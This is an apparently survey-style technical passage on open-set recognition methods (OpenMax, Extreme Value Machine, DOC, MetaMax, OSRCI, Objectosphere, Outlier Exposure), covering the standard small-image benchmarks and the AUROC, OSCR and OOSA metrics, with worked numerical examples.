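In *DOC*, Shu, Xu and Liu (2017) object to tuning OpenMax on open-set images, because this requires examples of classes that are supposed to be unknown. They also argue that OpenMax assumes an input with similar logits for several classes is more likely to be unknown, when it may just be hard to classify. The second objection applies better to thresholded softmax, because OpenMax bases its outlier probabilities on distance from a class mean. An even spread of logits therefore counts as normal if it is typical of the class.

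OpenMax also has limited resistance to adversarial images. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) cites a comparison by Rozsa and colleagues in which OpenMax was more robust than softmax but still failed against more sophisticated attacks.

A deeper problem is that OpenMax does not train the network to separate known from unknown classes, so it cannot undo overlaps the network has already created between them. Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues (2024) make this point in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* about postprocessors in general, which are rules applied to a trained network's outputs or features without retraining it. The point therefore also applies to later postprocessors such as PostMax and GHOST.

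Their experiments show how much the training can matter. In one test, the known classes were all types of dog and the unknown classes were very different from dogs. With a ResNet-50, a deeper network than AlexNet, trained in the ordinary way, OpenMax had an AUROC of 75.9% on the unknown classes. Bisgin and colleagues then trained the network on known unknowns too, teaching it to give every dog class the same probability when shown an image from another class. OpenMax's AUROC rose to 82.7%. (Their version of OpenMax measured a rescaled cosine distance between features, not logits, so it differs somewhat from the 2016 method.)

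The Weibull fit is another weakness. In *The Extreme Value Machine*, Rudd, Jain and colleagues (2015) point out that extreme value theory determines the family of distributions but provides no principled way to choose the tail size. For their own method they chose it by cross-validation, which selected 75 points on a dataset of letters, about 0.5% of the training set, and 33,998 on ImageNet, about half the training set. They recognise that half of the data is not really a tail. They suggest that the right size depends on the number of classes and feature dimensions, but two datasets are too few to establish this.

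A tail can also be too small. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* fits Weibull distributions to a different kind of score and reports that small tails hurt performance on a face dataset when there were many unknown classes. Seven of the known people had fewer than 100 images each, so a tail containing a small fraction of those images had too few values for a good fit.

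### The Extreme Value Machine

The Extreme Value Machine (EVM) replaces the single mean of each class with many training points and uses the distances between classes to set how far each point's influence extends. OpenMax uses only the spread of each class around its own mean.

For a training point *x_i*, say a photograph of a cat, the EVM measures the distance to the training points of all other classes and halves it. Half the distance to a dog is where the border would lie if that dog were the cat's nearest neighbour from another class. The EVM fits a Weibull distribution to the smallest of these half-distances. The probability that a new input *x'* falls inside the cat's margin is then

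$$\Psi_i(x')=\exp\left(-\left(\frac{\lVert x_i-x'\rVert}{\lambda_i}\right)^{\kappa_i}\right)$$

where *λ_i* and *κ_i* are the scale and shape of the fitted distribution. The bare exponential is a mistake in OpenMax's printed algorithm, but here it is correct, because the EVM needs a probability that falls with distance. With *λ* = 4 and *κ* = 2, the probability is 0.78 at a distance of 2, 0.37 at a distance of 4 and 0.02 at a distance of 8. The score for a class is the highest probability that any of its points gives. If no class reaches a threshold *δ*, the answer is "unknown".

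Keeping every training point would take a lot of memory and computation, so the EVM drops redundant ones. A point is redundant if another point of the same class already gives it a probability of at least 0.5. A greedy algorithm looks for a small set of points that covers the whole class, and Rudd and colleagues call these points extreme vectors. With 200 ImageNet classes, the EVM kept 74,845 of 255,224 points. Adding a new class is also easy because the EVM fits models for the new points and repeats the reduction, without retraining a network.

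Rudd and colleagues did not compare the EVM with OpenMax. In a test with 15 known letters and up to 11 unknown ones, the EVM performed about as well as the W-SVM and required much less computation. On ImageNet, using AlexNet features, it clearly beat NNO, the method based on distances from class means. This required cosine distance, because Euclidean distance worked poorly on these features.

Bisgin and colleagues later compared the EVM and OpenMax on the same networks, and which did better depended on how the network was trained. In the test with dogs, the EVM had the higher AUROC on the ordinary network, 82.0% against 75.9%. On the network trained with known unknowns, the EVM fell to 79.2% while OpenMax rose to 82.7%. The maximum logit score (MLS), which uses the largest logit as a score for being known and requires no fitting, reached 85.2% on the ordinary network, higher than both Weibull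 methods.

Margins set by the other known classes can be too wide when those classes are far apart. If the known classes are cats and lorries, every cat gets a wide margin, and a fox may well fall inside it. Adding dogs to the training data would shrink the margins, although nothing about cats or foxes has changed. Mahdavi and Carvalho likewise warn that the EVM may fail when unknown classes are arranged differently from known ones. They point to two classifiers, introduced in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification* (2018), that use an input's distance from the training data, regardless of how the known classes are arranged.

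### DOC and one sigmoid per class

Deep Open Classification (DOC) changes the network's training. Shu and colleagues designed it for text, for example to sort messages by topic and reject messages on new topics. They replaced softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class:

$$\sigma(z_i)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_i}}$$

Each sigmoid estimates the probability that a message belongs to one class, such as hockey, and the probabilities need not sum to 1. During training, messages about hockey are positive examples for the hockey output and all other messages are negative ones. If every output is below its threshold, DOC rejects the message. Otherwise it assigns the message to the class with the highest probability.

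For the logits −8, −9 and −10, softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.67, just as it would for 2, 1 and 0. A sigmoid gives it 0.0003, so DOC would reject the input.

Sigmoids also change what the network learns from examples of other classes. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* explains that softmax training nearly stops lowering a wrong class's logit once the correct class's logit is much higher. If the correct class has a logit of 10 and a wrong one has a logit of 3, the gradient on the wrong logit is proportional to that class's probability, which is about 0.001 under softmax but 0.95 under a sigmoid. A network with sigmoid outputs therefore keeps learning that the example does not belong to that class.

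The usual threshold for a sigmoid is 0.5, but training examples of a class often score well above that, which leaves a gap that unknown inputs can fall into. DOC raises the threshold for each class according to how much its training probabilities vary. It treats them as the lower half of a normal distribution centred on 1, adds a mirror image above 1, and calculates the standard deviation *σ_i*. The threshold is

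$$t_i=\max(0.5,\;1-3\sigma_i)$$

A standard deviation of 0.05 gives a threshold of 0.85, while 0.2 would give 0.4, so the threshold stays at 0.5.

Shu and colleagues describe this as reducing open space risk, but it doesn't bound the accepted region. A sigmoid always increases with its logit, so each class still accepts everything on one side of a plane in the space of the last hidden layer. A higher threshold only moves the plane closer to the training examples. In this respect, DOC has a weaker guarantee than OpenMax.

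It nevertheless did much better in their experiments, which used 20 Newsgroups, a collection of messages on 20 topics, and Amazon reviews of 50 types of product. They trained on a quarter, half or three quarters of the classes and tested on all of them. The score is the macro-F1, in percent, which averages the F-measure over the known classes and the reject class.

| Dataset | Share of classes known | OpenMax | DOC, threshold 0.5 | DOC, fitted thresholds |
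|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 25% | 35.7 | 75.9 | 82.3 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 50% | 59.9 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 75% | 76.2 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| Product reviews | 25% | 41.6 | 51.1 | 61.2 |
| Product reviews | 50% | 57.0 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| Product reviews | 75% | 64.2 | 66.2 | 66.6 |

With a quarter of the newsgroups known, DOC beat OpenMax by 47 points. Replacing OpenMax and its softmax network with sigmoids at a fixed threshold accounted for 40 of those points. On the reviews, DOC's fitted thresholds accounted for about half of its lead. They slightly lowered the score when most newsgroups were known, because they also reject some messages on known topics. *Open-world Learning and Application to Product Classification* (2018) found a similar trade-off.

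In this comparison, Shu and colleagues ran OpenMax with its default tail size of 20, and their validation data contained no unknown classes on which to tune it. An older SVM method for text also beat OpenMax by 14 to 24 points when a quarter of the classes were known. The experiment is a fair test of methods that must work without examples of unknown classes, but it does not show how well a tuned OpenMax would do on text.

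Some evidence suggests that the advantage extends to images. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* compared DOC with OpenMax and G-OpenMax, a variant that trains on synthetic unknowns, using the same base network for all three. DOC had a higher F-measure on both handwritten characters and faces. The paper's own method, which gives each class a small network before its sigmoid, did better still in most of these tests. When trained on 40 classes from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, this method was slightly behind the softmax-based methods with 5 or 10 unknown classes but overtook them as the number grew. Sigmoids therefore seem to help most when a large share of the inputs is unknown.

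### MetaMax

MetaMax, by Lyu and colleagues, again leaves the network unchanged. It keeps OpenMax's idea of moving activation to an unknown class but removes the class means and distances. For each class, it takes the training images' logits for all the other classes, such as the "dog" and "rabbit" logits of cat images. These are the non-match scores, and MetaMax fits a Weibull distribution to the highest of them.

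With six known classes, MetaMax gets five non-match scores from each image, whereas OpenMax gets one distance. Lyu and colleagues argue that the additional data makes the Weibull model more accurate. However, MetaMax still fits the model to only a small number of the highest scores. The larger pool makes those scores more extreme but doesn't increase the number used in the fit.

For a new image, MetaMax revises the highest logits except the top one, so the top class always keeps its full logit. In the earlier example of a distant image with logits 6, 3 and 1, OpenMax gave the unknown class a logit of 6.6 and rejected the image. MetaMax can move at most 3 + 1 = 4 to the unknown class, so it accepts the image as class 1 whatever the Weibull models output. It can reject an image only if the lower-ranked classes together have more activation than the top class. As published, the algorithm is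 closer to a test of uncertainty, and it would accept a fooling image with one high logit and very low ones elsewhere.

Lyu and colleagues tested MetaMax on handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN) and small photographs (CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet), holding out some classes of each dataset as unknown. They did not test fooling images. With three networks on each dataset, MetaMax had a higher F-measure than OpenMax in all 12 comparisons, by 2.4 to 6.6 points. On CIFAR-10 with DenseNet, the strongest of the three networks on that dataset, MetaMax scored 0.711 and OpenMax 0.669.

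Tail size also had very little effect on MetaMax's performance. On CIFAR-10, the F-measure stayed at 0.711 whether the Weibull fit used 2 values or 30. Lyu and colleagues present this as robustness, which is useful in practice. But two values barely determine a Weibull curve, so the result also suggests that the curve's exact shape contributes little to MetaMax's performance.

The choice of network mattered about as much as the choice between OpenMax and MetaMax. OpenMax on DenseNet had F-measures of 0.758, 0.815, 0.669 and 0.627 on the four datasets. MetaMax on the older VGGNet had 0.752, 0.817, 0.654 and 0.618.

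## The common tests and their metrics

The papers that introduced OpenMax, DOC and the Extreme Value Machine each used a different test, so their published scores are hard to compare. *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018) used a set of small image tests to evaluate a method that trains on synthetic unknowns. Later papers adopted these tests, and *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition* (van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues, 2026) still treats them as the standard small-scale benchmarks.

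### The splits and their openness

Each test picks some classes at random as known and others as unknown. The network trains only on images of the known classes and is then tested on held-out images from both groups. In MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers) and CIFAR-10 (photographs), six of the ten classes are known and four are unknown.

CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 take four known classes from CIFAR-10 and 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10. TinyImageNet contains shrunken photographs from 200 ImageNet classes, 20 of them known and 180 unknown. As Chen, Peng and colleagues (2021) describe in *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition*, the usual procedure is to repeat each test with five random choices of classes and average the AUROC.

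Scheirer and colleagues had earlier proposed a measure of how many new classes a test contains, called openness:

$$\text{openness}=1-\sqrt{\frac{2\,N_{\text{train}}}{N_{\text{test}}+N_{\text{target}}}}$$

Here *N_train* is the number of classes in training, *N_test* is the number in the test, and *N_target* is the number the system must recognise. If the test adds no new classes, all three are equal and openness is 0. Openness approaches 1 as the number of unknown classes grows.

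The formula counts training and target classes separately because some early experiments also trained on classes that the system did not have to name. The 1-vs-Set test described earlier had one target class, six training classes and 88 test classes, so its openness was about 63%. In the newer tests, the training and target classes are the same. With six known and four unknown classes, the openness is 1 − √(12/16), or about 13%.

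| Test | Known classes | Unknown classes | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 4 | 13% |
| CIFAR+10 | 4 | 10 | 33% |
| CIFAR+50 | 4 | 50 | 63% |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 180 | 57% |

Openness is a poor measure of difficulty because it depends only on the number of classes, not on how much they look alike. All nine methods that Chen and colleagues compared had a higher AUROC on CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 than on the CIFAR-10 split, which has much lower openness.

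### Why AUROC replaced the F-measure

An F-measure depends on how many unknown examples the test contains, as well as on the threshold. Suppose a classifier accepts and correctly labels 900 of 1,000 known examples, rejects the other 100, and wrongly accepts 20% of unknown examples. If the test has 1,000 unknown examples, the F-measure is 0.86. If it has 10,000, the F-measure falls to 0.46 for the same classifier. AUROC would not change, apart from sampling noise.

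Neal and colleagues chose AUROC because nobody knows during training how common unknown classes will be. They also objected that F-measures and overall accuracy depend on arbitrary calibration settings as well as the quality of the model. On their TinyImageNet test, with 2,000 known images and 18,000 unknown ones, a system that rejected every image would be 90% accurate.

*Operational Open-Set Recognition and PostMax Refinement* (Cruz, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2024) raises another problem with the macro-averaged F-measure, which treats "unknown" as one more class. The measure requires a different threshold for each class, so the same image can count as several known classes and as unknown at once.

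AUROC doesn't measure whether a system labels known examples correctly, so Neal and colleagues also reported closed-set accuracy, measured on the known classes with rejection switched off. However, these two numbers don't show whether the known examples a system accepts are the ones it labels correctly.

### The open-set classification rate

Dhamija, Günther and Boult introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) in 2018 to measure labelling and rejection together. It uses two rates. The correct classification rate (CCR) is the share of known examples that have the right label and a score of at least *θ*, the threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unknown examples with a score of at least *θ*:

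$$\mathrm{CCR}(\theta)=\frac{|\{x\in K:\ \hat y(x)=y(x),\ s(x)\ge\theta\}|}{|K|},\qquad \mathrm{FPR}(\theta)=\frac{|\{x\in U:\ s(x)\ge\theta\}|}{|U|}$$

*K* and *U* are the sets of known and unknown test examples, *s(x)* is the score for being known, *ŷ(x)* is the predicted label, and *y(x)* is the true label. Lowering the threshold step by step gives a curve of CCR against FPR. Papers often report the area under this curve.

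Suppose a test has three known examples, with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two unknown examples, with scores of 0.7 and 0.5. The network labels the first and third known examples correctly and the second incorrectly. The table adds the true positive rate (TPR), the share of known examples that the system accepts, whether or not it labels them correctly. AUROC is the area under the curve of TPR plotted against FPR.

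| Threshold | Newly accepted example | CCR | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Known, right label | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 0.8 | Known, wrong label | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Unknown | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | Known, right label | 2/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | Unknown | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |

CCR is 1/3 for FPR between 0 and 1/2, and 2/3 for FPR between 1/2 and 1. The OSCR area is therefore 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. The same calculation with TPR gives an AUROC of 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1 = 5/6. Counting pairs of one known and one unknown example gives the same results. The known example has the higher score in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6. It is misclassified in two of those five, which leaves three of the six pairs for OSCR, or 1/2.

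For the same model and score, the area under the OSCR curve can't exceed AUROC. Every example that counts toward CCR also counts toward TPR, so CCR(*θ*) ≤ TPR(*θ*) at every threshold. Both curves use the same FPR, so the OSCR curve never rises above the ROC curve. Its area also can't exceed closed-set accuracy, because CCR never does.

The difference between the two areas is the share of pairs in which a mislabelled known example outscores an unknown one. It cannot exceed the closed-set error rate, which is 1/3 in the example. On CIFAR+10, van den Bergh and colleagues measured a closed-set accuracy of 97.0% for an ordinary network, so the areas could differ by no more than 3 points. With maximum softmax probability (MSP) as the score, AUROC was 93.7% and the OSCR area was 92.2%. OSCR is more informative on harder tests, where the network mislabels more known examples.

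The bound also helps check published tables. Chen and colleagues list an AUROC of 67.7% and an OSCR of 83.8% for softmax on CIFAR-10, but no single network and score could produce both. The AUROC matches the one Neal and colleagues had reported, while Chen and colleagues trained a new baseline with cross-entropy, the usual loss for softmax classifiers, for their OSCR experiment. The two softmax rows therefore describe different networks.

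Both areas average over all false positive rates, including rates that would be unacceptable in practice. In the CIFAR+10 experiment by van den Bergh and colleagues, the postprocessor GHOST had a higher AUROC than MSP (95.1% against 93.7%) and a slightly larger OSCR area. But at an FPR of 1%, meaning that 1% of unknown examples were accepted, the CCR was 28.1% with GHOST and 63.8% with MSP. At an FPR of 10%, GHOST was ahead again. MSP would have been a much better choice for a system that must rarely accept an unknown input, but only the full curve shows this. *SmoothOperator* (2026), on fine-grained open-set recognition, plots full OSCR curves for this kind of comparison.

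### Limits of the small tests

There are 210 ways to split ten classes into six known and four unknown, and researchers usually test five. Some splits are harder than others. A network trained on cats but not dogs, for example, will probably reject dogs less reliably than lorries. In Neal and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, the average AUROCs of four methods differed by at most 2.4 points, while each method's standard deviation across splits was about 4 points.

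That variation matters less if all methods use the same splits, because researchers can then compare them split by split. Van den Bergh and colleagues reused the class choices of Chen and colleagues for this reason. But an average with a standard deviation doesn't show whether one method won on all five splits or did very well on one. The reported deviations are also not always reliable. Chen and colleagues list the same averages as Neal and colleagues for four methods but different standard deviations, such as 3.2 instead of 3.8 points for softmax on CIFAR-10.

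The images are also tiny. MNIST digits measure 28 by 28 pixels, and SVHN and CIFAR images measure 32 by 32. Neal and colleagues shrank TinyImageNet to 32 by 32 as well, but Chen and colleagues used 64 by 64, which has four times as many pixels. Two TinyImageNet scores may therefore come from noticeably different tasks.

Cruz and colleagues argue that small images and few classes make these tests a poor guide to practical use, and Bisgin and colleagues also say that limited experiments make real-world performance difficult to assess. Earlier work on small datasets found that unknown inputs tend to have a smaller feature magnitude (the length of the feature vector), but Cruz and colleagues found the opposite in several networks trained on ImageNet. A method that detects unknowns by their small magnitude could therefore do well on CIFAR-10 and fail on larger photographs.

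In *Learning Open Set Network with Discriminative Reciprocal Points*, Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2020) built a larger test from 320,000 images of aircraft in 300 classes. Each class has between 100 and 10,000 images, which is closer to the uneven data that many real systems learn from.

CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 have a further weakness because their known and unknown classes come from different datasets. If the datasets differ in how their images were collected or processed, a network could tell which dataset an image came from without recognising that its class is new. This matters less for two similar sets of photographs than for digits and photographs, but even slight differences can matter. When van den Bergh and colleagues tested digits against letters, they replaced the original MNIST digits with another version because the letters looked softer and thicker than the originals.

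The known test images, by contrast, are very similar to the training images, since they come from the same dataset. Cruz and colleagues describe a system that had to recognise familiar objects in snow and fog, which make the images look unusual. A method that rejects anything unusual could score well on the standard tests but wrongly reject these images.

### Choosing a threshold before the test

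An engineer can't choose a threshold from AUROC alone. The engineer can use an OSCR curve to choose one, such as the threshold that accepts 1% of unknown examples, but this uses the unknown examples in the test set. The standard splits of MNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet assign every class to either the known or the unknown group, so no classes remain for choosing a threshold or tuning other settings.

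Cruz and colleagues proposed operational open-set accuracy (OOSA) to include this choice in the evaluation. They first define open-set accuracy (OSA) at a threshold:

$$\mathrm{OSA}(\theta)=\alpha\,\mathrm{CCR}(\theta)+(1-\alpha)\,(1-\mathrm{FPR}(\theta))$$

The second term contains the share of unknown examples that the system rejects. If *α* equals the share of known examples in the data, OSA is the share of all examples that the system either labels correctly, if they are known, or rejects, if they are unknown. An engineer who cares more about one kind of error can change *α*.

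OOSA is the OSA on the test set at a threshold fixed beforehand. The threshold is the one that gives the highest OSA on a validation set of known examples and a surrogate set of unknown ones. The test uses new images of the known classes and different unknown classes.

In the example with five scores, *α* is 3/5. A threshold of 0.75 accepts the two highest-scoring known examples, one with the wrong label, and rejects both unknown ones, so the OSA is 3/5. A threshold of 0.65 also accepts the unknown example at 0.7, and the OSA drops to 2/5. AUROC and the OSCR area are the same in both cases, but the engineer gets a worse system if the surrogate set leads to the lower threshold.

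Results therefore depend on the surrogate set. In one test, Cruz and colleagues chose thresholds using ImageNet unknowns that were easy to tell from the known classes, then tested on unknowns that were much more similar to those classes. With one of their networks, their postprocessor, PostMax, had a higher AUROC than MSP (0.77 against 0.73) but a lower OOSA (0.634 against 0.673). PostMax ranked the images better, but its threshold suited the test less well. The similarity of the unknowns may not be the only reason, because the validation data had equal numbers of known and unknown images, while the test had almost five unknown images for each known one.

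This again makes the score depend on the mixture of known and unknown inputs, which Neal and colleagues chose AUROC to avoid. Cruz and colleagues accept this dependence because they think engineers usually know roughly how many unknown inputs to expect. They also argue that most applications can tolerate a moderate false positive rate, but they still consider the OSCR curve valuable for exceptions such as open-set face recognition. *COSTARR* (2025), which introduces a later open-set method, uses OOSA as its main measure and also reports OSCR curves and AUROC.

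## Training with stand-ins for unknown classes

OpenMax, MetaMax and the Extreme Value Machine leave the network's features unchanged, so they cannot separate known and unknown images whose features overlap. Another approach changes what the network trains on. Since a network that classifies cats and dogs cannot train on every other animal, it trains on some substitutes in the hope that it will also reject a horse.

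The simplest way to train with stand-ins is to add one output to a network with *K* known classes. Known images keep their labels, every stand-in gets the label *K* + 1, and the network trains with cross-entropy as usual. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) point out in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that object detectors have long worked this way, training a "background" class on image regions that contain no object of interest. They knew of no formal test of whether such a class also catches kinds of objects that were absent from training.

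At test time, the probability of class *K* + 1 can serve as the score for being unknown. Van den Bergh and colleagues instead use the largest probability among the known classes. They argue that this loses nothing, because the probabilities sum to 1, so when class *K* + 1 has a high probability, all the others must be low.

Getting the stand-ins is the harder problem. Some methods generate them from the known classes, and others use real images of things outside those classes.

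### G-OpenMax: mixing known classes

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. As training proceeds, the generator's images become more realistic. The space of the generator's inputs is called the latent space, and a small move in it usually changes the image only slightly.

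In G-OpenMax, Ge and colleagues use a GAN whose generator also takes a code for the desired class. With three known classes, the codes are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). After training, they give the generator codes that belong to no class, such as (0.6, 0.7, −0.3). They draw all but one of each code's entries at random, for example from a normal distribution, and set the last so that the entries sum to 1.

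Ge and colleagues expect mixing to work better in the latent space, where the generator has separated the class from other properties of the image. Mixing the images themselves would not work, because averaging photographs of two birds does not produce a realistic third kind of bird.

Some mixed codes still produce an ordinary member of a known class, so the method filters the images. It treats the class with the largest weight in the code as the true label and labels each image with a classifier trained on the known classes. Images that get a different label become training examples for class *K* + 1. This filter is fairly crude because it can keep ordinary images of known classes. If a code with most weight on "1" produces a clear 7, the classifier correctly labels it "7", and the new network is then trained to treat this 7 as unknown.

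The new network has *K* + 1 outputs, and G-OpenMax applies OpenMax to all of them, with a Weibull model for the unknown class too.

Ge and colleagues tested G-OpenMax on MNIST, with six known digits, and on HASYv2, a collection of handwritten symbols, with 60 known and 35 unknown classes. It had a higher F-measure than OpenMax on both. With the best threshold, its accuracy on unknown images was up to about 10 percentage points higher. A generator trained on the digits 2 to 7 produced images that looked like 8s and 9s.

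Ge and colleagues also tested the network with the extra class but without OpenMax. On MNIST with four unknown digits, its F-measure was about the same as OpenMax's, so the generated images alone helped about as much as the Weibull models. The images helped less on HASYv2. Training a generator on all 60 classes was difficult, so they trained generators on 20 randomly chosen classes at a time, and some of the resulting symbols were hard to interpret.

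On ImageNet, G-OpenMax brought no obvious improvement. Some mixtures had unrealistic colours and shapes, while others looked like a single known class. Ge and colleagues suggest that ImageNet classes are too varied to share many features, so mixing their codes works little better than mixing pixels. Unlike a lorry and a mushroom, digits are all made of similar strokes, so a new combination of strokes may well be another character.

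### OSRCI: searching near a real image

Neal and colleagues start from a real image and change it until the classifier no longer recognises it. They call the result a counterfactual image because it shows what the original might look like if it belonged to no known class. Later papers call the method OSRCI, after the title of Neal and colleagues' paper.

Neal and colleagues train an encoder *E*, which maps an image *x* to a point *E(x)* in the latent space, together with the generator *G*, which turns that point back into an image. The training loss is lower when the generated image is close to the original and the discriminator scores it as realistic. Separately, they train an ordinary classifier *C* on the *K* known classes.

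For a randomly chosen training image *x*, the method then looks for the latent point

$$z^*=\arg\min_z\;\lVert z-E(x)\rVert_2^2+\log\left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{K}e^{C(G(z))_i}\right)$$

where *C(G(z))_i* is the logit of class *i* for the generated image. The first term keeps the new image similar to the original, and the second is small only when the logits of all the known classes are low.

The second term is the negative log probability of an extra class whose logit is fixed at 0. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the exponentials sum to 11.11 and the extra class adds 1, so the term is log 12.11, or about 2.49. For logits of −8, −9 and −10, it is only 0.0005. Because the extra logit is fixed, the absolute level of the other logits matters, unlike in ordinary softmax. An image with logits of 5, 5 and 5 has a penalty of 6.1, which pushes the search away from images that merely look like several classes at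 once.

The search takes a fixed number of gradient steps. Searching over pixels would tend to produce adversarial images, so the search runs in the latent space, which restricts the result to images the generator can produce. This restriction does not guarantee that the image has left its class, because the only test is the classifier's response. A cat in an unusual pose could also have low logits, and the method would then label it unknown.

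Neal and colleagues generated 6,400 such images for each experiment, labelled them as class *K* + 1, and trained a new classifier that started from the old one's weights. The table gives their AUROCs in percent. The G-OpenMax column shows results for their own variant of that method, which interpolates between two encoded images and keeps the generated images for which the classifier's highest class probability is below 0.5.

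| Test | Softmax threshold | OpenMax | G-OpenMax variant | OSRCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8 | 98.1 | 98.4 | 98.8 |
| SVHN | 88.6 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 91.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 69.5 | 67.5 | 69.9 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 82.7 | 83.8 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| TinyImageNet | 57.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 58.6 |

OSRCI came first on all six tests, but its lead over the next-best method was at most 1.4 points, and on TinyImageNet it was not far above chance. Closed-set accuracy on CIFAR-10 also rose, from 80.1% to 82.1%, so part of the gain may come from a better classifier overall. The results do support the narrower claim that the choice of generated images matters. On CIFAR-10, images from the latent search helped slightly, while interpolated images did not help.

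### Real images and the Entropic Open-Set loss

Using real photographs of objects outside the known classes takes less computation than training a GAN, and the images are always realistic. Dhamija and colleagues used such photographs as known unknowns, but objected to putting them all in one extra class. Such a class requires the network to map birds, lorries and house numbers to the same region of feature space, even when some of them resemble a known class.

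Dhamija and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits, without any unknown examples, and then showed it characters from Devanagari, the script used to write Hindi. The average feature magnitude was 94.9 for the digits and only 32.3 for the Devanagari characters. They then designed two losses to strengthen the network's tendency to respond more weakly to unfamiliar shapes.

The Entropic Open-Set loss keeps the *K* outputs and teaches the network to spread its probability evenly when it sees a known unknown. If *p_c(x)* is the softmax probability of class *c*, the loss is

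$$J_E(x)=\begin{cases}-\log p_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to known class } c\\[4pt] -\dfrac{1}{K}\displaystyle\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x) & \text{if } x \text{ is a known unknown}\end{cases}$$

The first line is ordinary cross-entropy. The second line is smallest when every probability is 1/*K*. Suppose a network for cats, dogs and rabbits gives a photograph of a lorry the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The loss is then 1.41, compared with 1.10 for three equal probabilities. The gradient on each logit is *p_c* − 1/*K*, so a training step lowers the logit for "cat" and raises the logit for "rabbit".

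This also tends to shorten the feature vector. If the final layer has no constant terms, each logit is the product of a weight vector *W_c* and the features *F(x)*, so a zero feature vector makes every logit 0 and every probability 1/*K*, which minimizes the loss. The loss does not require short feature vectors, however, because any vector that gives all classes equal logits also minimizes it.

### The Objectosphere loss

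To require them, Dhamija and colleagues added a term for the magnitude itself:

$$J_R(x)=J_E(x)+\lambda\begin{cases}\max(\xi-\lVert F(x)\rVert,\,0)^2 & \text{if } x \text{ belongs to a known class}\\[4pt] \lVert F(x)\rVert^2 & \text{if } x \text{ is a known unknown}\end{cases}$$

This is the Objectosphere loss, where the constant *ξ* is the minimum magnitude for known images and *λ* weights the new term. With *ξ* = 10, a cat with a magnitude of 7 adds a penalty of 9*λ*, and a cat with a magnitude of 12 adds none. A known unknown, such as a lorry, with a magnitude of 3 also adds 9*λ*. For known unknowns, zero is now the only feature vector that minimizes the loss. Because the loss separates the two groups by magnitude, the product of the softmax probability and the magnitude can also serve as the score.

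Both losses had the intended effect in the test with digits. The average feature magnitude for Devanagari characters fell from 32.3 to 1.5 with the Entropic Open-Set loss and to 2.2 with Objectosphere, although Latin letters were the only known unknowns in training. Digits averaged 50.1 with the first loss and 76.8 with the second. Entropy measures how evenly the softmax output spreads probability across the classes. For Devanagari characters, it rose from 0.32 to about 2.0 with both losses, out of a maximum of 2.3 for ten classes.

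The next table shows the correct classification rate, in percent, at a threshold that accepts 1% of the unknown images. In the last two rows, the known classes are the ten in CIFAR-10, and the known unknowns are half of CIFAR-100's groups of classes.

| Known images | Unknown images | Softmax | Extra class | Entropic Open-Set | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Devanagari | 7.8 | 75.3 | 95.8 | 96.6 |
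| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 92.9 | 97.3 | 98.0 | 97.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4 | 34.3 | 35.0 | 36.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 46.0 | 48.0 | 42.8 | 50.7 |

The softmax network was trained without known unknowns, so the fairer comparison is with the network that has an extra class for them, which was trained on the same images as the new losses. The new losses did far better than this network on Devanagari characters. On photographs, Objectosphere led it by less than 3 points, and the Entropic Open-Set loss did worse than plain softmax when the unknown images were house numbers. Multiplying the scores by the feature magnitude made a larger difference, raising Objectosphere's result from 36.0% to 43.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 50.7% to 54.5% on SVHN.

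Objectosphere also needs suitable values for *λ* and *ξ*. Dhamija and colleagues suggest training on half of the known unknown classes and choosing the values on the other half, which requires extra training runs.

### Outlier Exposure

Outlier Exposure uses nearly the same loss with far more varied data. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, took a trained classifier and continued training it on

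$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{known}}\left[-\log p_y(x)\right]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outliers}}\left[-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\log p_c(x)\right]$$

where *y* is the correct class of a known image. Van den Bergh and colleagues call this essentially equivalent to the Entropic Open-Set loss, except that *λ* makes it easier to set the weight of the outliers. Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images and chose the value so that accuracy on the known classes hardly changed.

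The outliers for small images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of images from the web. Those for larger images came from the full ImageNet, which has roughly 22,000 classes, excluding the 1,000 in the usual benchmark. With MSP as the score, the average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and from 64.9% to 92.2% for one trained on TinyImageNet.

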